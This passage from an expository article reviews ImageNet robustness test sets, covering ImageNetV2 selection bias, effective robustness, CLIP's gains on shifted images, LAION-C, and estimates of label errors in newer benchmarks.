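$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

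Here $n$ is the number of votes per image, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the Flickr pool. With α = β = 2, 29% of the blend comes from the unfiltered pool when each image gets ten votes, and 9% when each gets 40.

To test this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues showed each one to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder. Adjusting for this difference reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Other methods corrected less of the gap, with simple reweighting leaving 5.7 points and a standard bias correction leaving 4.6.

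The adjustment also changed the slope of the line from 1.13, in their measurement, to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer models no longer appear to gain more on new images than on old ones, but they do not clearly gain less either, so the results are still evidence against overfitting, though weaker than before.

Anzaku and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to scoring that accepts only one label per image. They found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original images. Across the 315 models they tested, top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. Multi-label accuracy fell by 0 to 11 points, and by less than one point for 78 of the models.

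But the two percentages come from different relabelling projects, and such counts vary widely. In ReImageNet, for example, 33.3% of the original images have several labels. Shankar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 images from each set and found several labels on 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old ones. The 4.4-point difference is barely larger than its sampling error of about 4.1 points. If ImageNetV2's annotators listed more classes per image, models would get extra credit on that set, and the accuracy gap would shrink for that reason alone.

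Extra labels also don't explain the whole drop. When Anzaku and colleagues compared images with equal numbers of labels and required the model to find every label, most comparisons still showed lower accuracy on ImageNetV2. The evidence for selection bias is stronger, because the same workers judged both sets. Both explanations can be partly right, since workers may be less likely to select a picture that shows the object among many others.

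### Hard photographs, drawings and odd angles

Four other test sets depart further from the original photographs.

| Test set | Source | Images | ImageNet classes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 200 | Unaltered photographs that are hard for networks |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 | Recognition without photographic texture |
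| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches from the web | 50,889 | 1,000 | Recognition from outlines, without colour |
| ObjectNet | Household objects that crowd workers photographed at home | 18,574 | 113 | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

ObjectNet has some classes that ImageNet lacks, so the table includes only the classes the two share. For sets with fewer than 1,000 classes, a fair comparison uses the original validation images of the same classes, because choosing among 113 or 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000.

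ImageNet-A scores need careful interpretation because the photographs were selected for their effect on one network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5% on it, the rate expected from random guessing. Above that level, each extra percentage point on the validation set came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This steep rise reflects how the set was filtered more than a sudden gain in robustness.

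### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually scores higher on all these sets, so a high score does not show that a model is robust. Taori and colleagues describe one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first model is more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second, even though it scores slightly lower on the new images.

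Their remedy is to compare each model with what its clean accuracy predicts. They took 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training and fitted a line that relates accuracy $x$ on the original images to expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ on the new ones:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a \log\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

The logarithms keep the predictions between 0 and 100%. The straight line for ImageNetV2, by contrast, would predict a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. Effective robustness is the distance above the fitted line:

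$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

A method can raise effective robustness, ρ, and still make a model less accurate on the new images. "Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" therefore also defines relative robustness, τ, as the change in accuracy on those images when the method is applied to a network.

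The straight line for ImageNetV2 is accurate enough in the middle of the range to use in an example. Suppose an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.5% on the original images and 64.7% on ImageNetV2, as the line predicts. A defended version scores 64.0% and 52.0%. The line predicts 1.11 × 64.0 − 20.2 = 50.8% on ImageNetV2, so the defended network's effective robustness is +1.2 points. Its relative robustness is 52.0 − 64.7 = −12.7 points. The defended network loses slightly less accuracy than its clean accuracy would suggest, but the ordinary one is the better choice for accuracy on ImageNetV2.

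### How the defences compare on natural images

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including adversarially trained networks, the noise-trained networks that Cohen and colleagues used for certification, and networks trained on corrupted images. The table shows how well effective robustness to corruptions or PGD attacks predicted effective robustness on unaltered images. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no prediction.

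| Test on natural images | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A network's resistance to adversarial attacks did not usefully predict its performance on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Resistance to corruptions also predicted little about performance on these datasets, though it was a better predictor for video frames. Networks trained on one type of corruption were mostly robust only to that type, and networks trained with PGD became worse at handling changes in contrast.

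Adversarial training helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames. In this test, a model is counted as correct only if it classifies a chosen frame and all the similar frames around it, up to 20, correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. Because these networks start from lower accuracy, the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 on the two sets, respectively.

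Adversarial training helped most clearly on ImageNet-R. A network with feature denoising and PGD training had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Adversarial training may help here because it makes a network rely less on fine texture, which paintings and sculptures do not reproduce. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that heavily distort training images, gave 11.2 points.

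More training data helped on several test sets, but not reliably. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs gained 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, fell by 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6, a gain of 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

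These results date from 2020, before the adversarially trained transformers that now lead RobustBench, so they do not establish how those models would perform on natural images.

### What CLIP changed

The largest improvement came a year later from OpenAI's CLIP, which had no adversarial training. It learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. To classify an ImageNet photograph, it compares the photograph with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the best match. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with an ordinary ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on the validation set.

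| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

CLIP and the ResNet-101 are equally accurate on the original images, so their accuracy there cannot explain the differences on the other test sets. The ImageNet-A figure exaggerates CLIP's advantage because that set consists of photographs that a ResNet-50, a network similar to the ResNet-101, had misclassified. CLIP's advantage is smallest on ImageNetV2, the set most like the original.

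Radford and colleagues then trained a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on the validation images rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other test sets fell slightly. The gain apparently came from learning patterns specific to ImageNet, which fits the later evidence that supervised models learn how its labellers chose labels.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested what made CLIP robust by varying the size and source of the training data, the use of captions and the training loss. They attributed nearly all the robustness to the diversity of the training images.

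CLIP's 400 million training images came from the web and are bound to include sketches, paintings and chairs in unusual positions, so the test images may not have been unfamiliar to it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches between training and test images mainly explained CLIP's accuracy. They removed web images that resembled the test images more closely than anything in ImageNet's own training set does, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near copies of the test images were not the main cause.

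The data still contained many drawings, though none so close to the test images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by some of the same researchers, separated natural photographs from renditions and trained CLIP on the photographs alone. CLIP's accuracy on renditions then dropped sharply. The two results are compatible because CLIP can recognize a sketch of a goldfish without having seen that particular sketch, even though much of its skill with sketches depends on having seen others.

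Another objection is that the fitted line describes networks trained on ImageNet, whose validation set resembles their training data. CLIP was trained on other data, so its ImageNet accuracy may understate how well it handles the kinds of images it was trained on. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) predicted accuracy from several test sets at once, including one drawn from web data, and much of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared. Its 88.9% on ImageNet-R is still just as useful in practice, but the result weakens the claim that CLIP handles unfamiliar images better than other models.

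### Corruptions the web does not contain

ImageNet-C has the same weakness as a test of recent models. Blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so a training set of billions of web images contains many of them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), named after a large public collection of web images, replaces the old corruptions with six artificial ones that are unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

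LAION-C's six distortions were difficult for the models of the time, including the multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues also tested people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. By contrast, when Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, they described classifiers as "decidedly subhuman" at handling damaged images. LAION-C's distortions will not stay unfamiliar to models forever, because anyone can now add them to a training set.

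Volkov and colleagues found in 2026 that more recent models still lose accuracy on unusual images. While relabelling the validation set, they marked objects that were toys, drawings or other imitations. They used these marks and the boxes around objects to run two tests on existing ImageNet images. One measures accuracy on 410 images whose only labelled object is an imitation. The other crops images to each of 96,051 boxes, so the model must classify the object without most of its surroundings. Both tests score models against the new labels.

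| Model | Images with one label | Imitations among them | All whole images | Cut-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74.5% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 59.7% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 89.7% | 85.9% | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| DINOv3 | 89.0% | 81.7% | 87.8% | 55.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 79.0% | 88.3% | 63.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 58.0% |

On imitations, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points for Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, and by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. With 410 images the sampling error is about four points, so chance could explain Gemma 4's drop but not EfficientNetV2's. EVA-02 still had the highest accuracy on imitations because its initial accuracy was so much higher.

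EVA-02 lost 33 points on cut-out objects and fell behind SigLIP 2 and Gemma 4. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised networks do poorly on small, tightly cropped objects because they were trained on whole photographs. Some of the loss may come from missing context, since a tiny car wheel is much easier to recognise when the car is visible.

### Label errors in the newer test sets

ImageNet-C uses the validation images with their 2012 labels, so it inherits the wrong ones directly. Most of the other sets have new images and new labels, and nobody has rechecked all of those as thoroughly as ReImageNet did the originals. Volkov and colleagues therefore estimated the errors from the answers of two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant, which tend to make different mistakes:

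1. They kept only the images on which both models gave the same answer, since a shared answer is more likely to be right.
2. On the original validation images, they counted how often a shared answer contradicted the ReImageNet labels. This gives the rate at which both models are wrong together.
3. On each newer set, they counted how often a shared answer contradicted that set's own label.
4. They attributed the excess over the rate in step 2 to wrong labels.

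The two models gave the same answer on 6,801 ImageNetV2 images, and that answer contradicted the label on 11.15% of them. The rate on the original images was 4.74%. The difference of 6.41 percentage points corresponds to about 436 wrong labels, or 4.4% of ImageNetV2.

| Test set | Shared answers | Contradict the set's label | Rate on original images, same classes | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
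| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that the newer sets inherit and amplify ImageNet's labelling errors. It is plausible that they inherit the errors, but the method does not establish that they amplify them. The rates on the original images use the corrected ReImageNet labels, so the table compares the newer sets with a corrected version of ImageNet. About 12% of the uncorrected 2012 labels are wrong, and nothing here shows that ImageNetV2 has a larger share of wrong labels.

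They call the estimates lower bounds because images on which the models disagree may also have wrong labels. But this assumes the models are as reliable on the newer images as on the old ones. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected to fool a network, so two models may well share more mistakes there, and some of the 14.80% would be model errors rather than label errors. ReImageNet also accepts any of several labels, while the newer sets normally give one label per image. If the models correctly name a second object in an image, this therefore counts as a label error in the newer sets but not in the original.

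Even a small share of wrong labels matters once scores are high. If the estimate for ImageNet-A is right, a classifier that named every object correctly would score at most about 94% on it.
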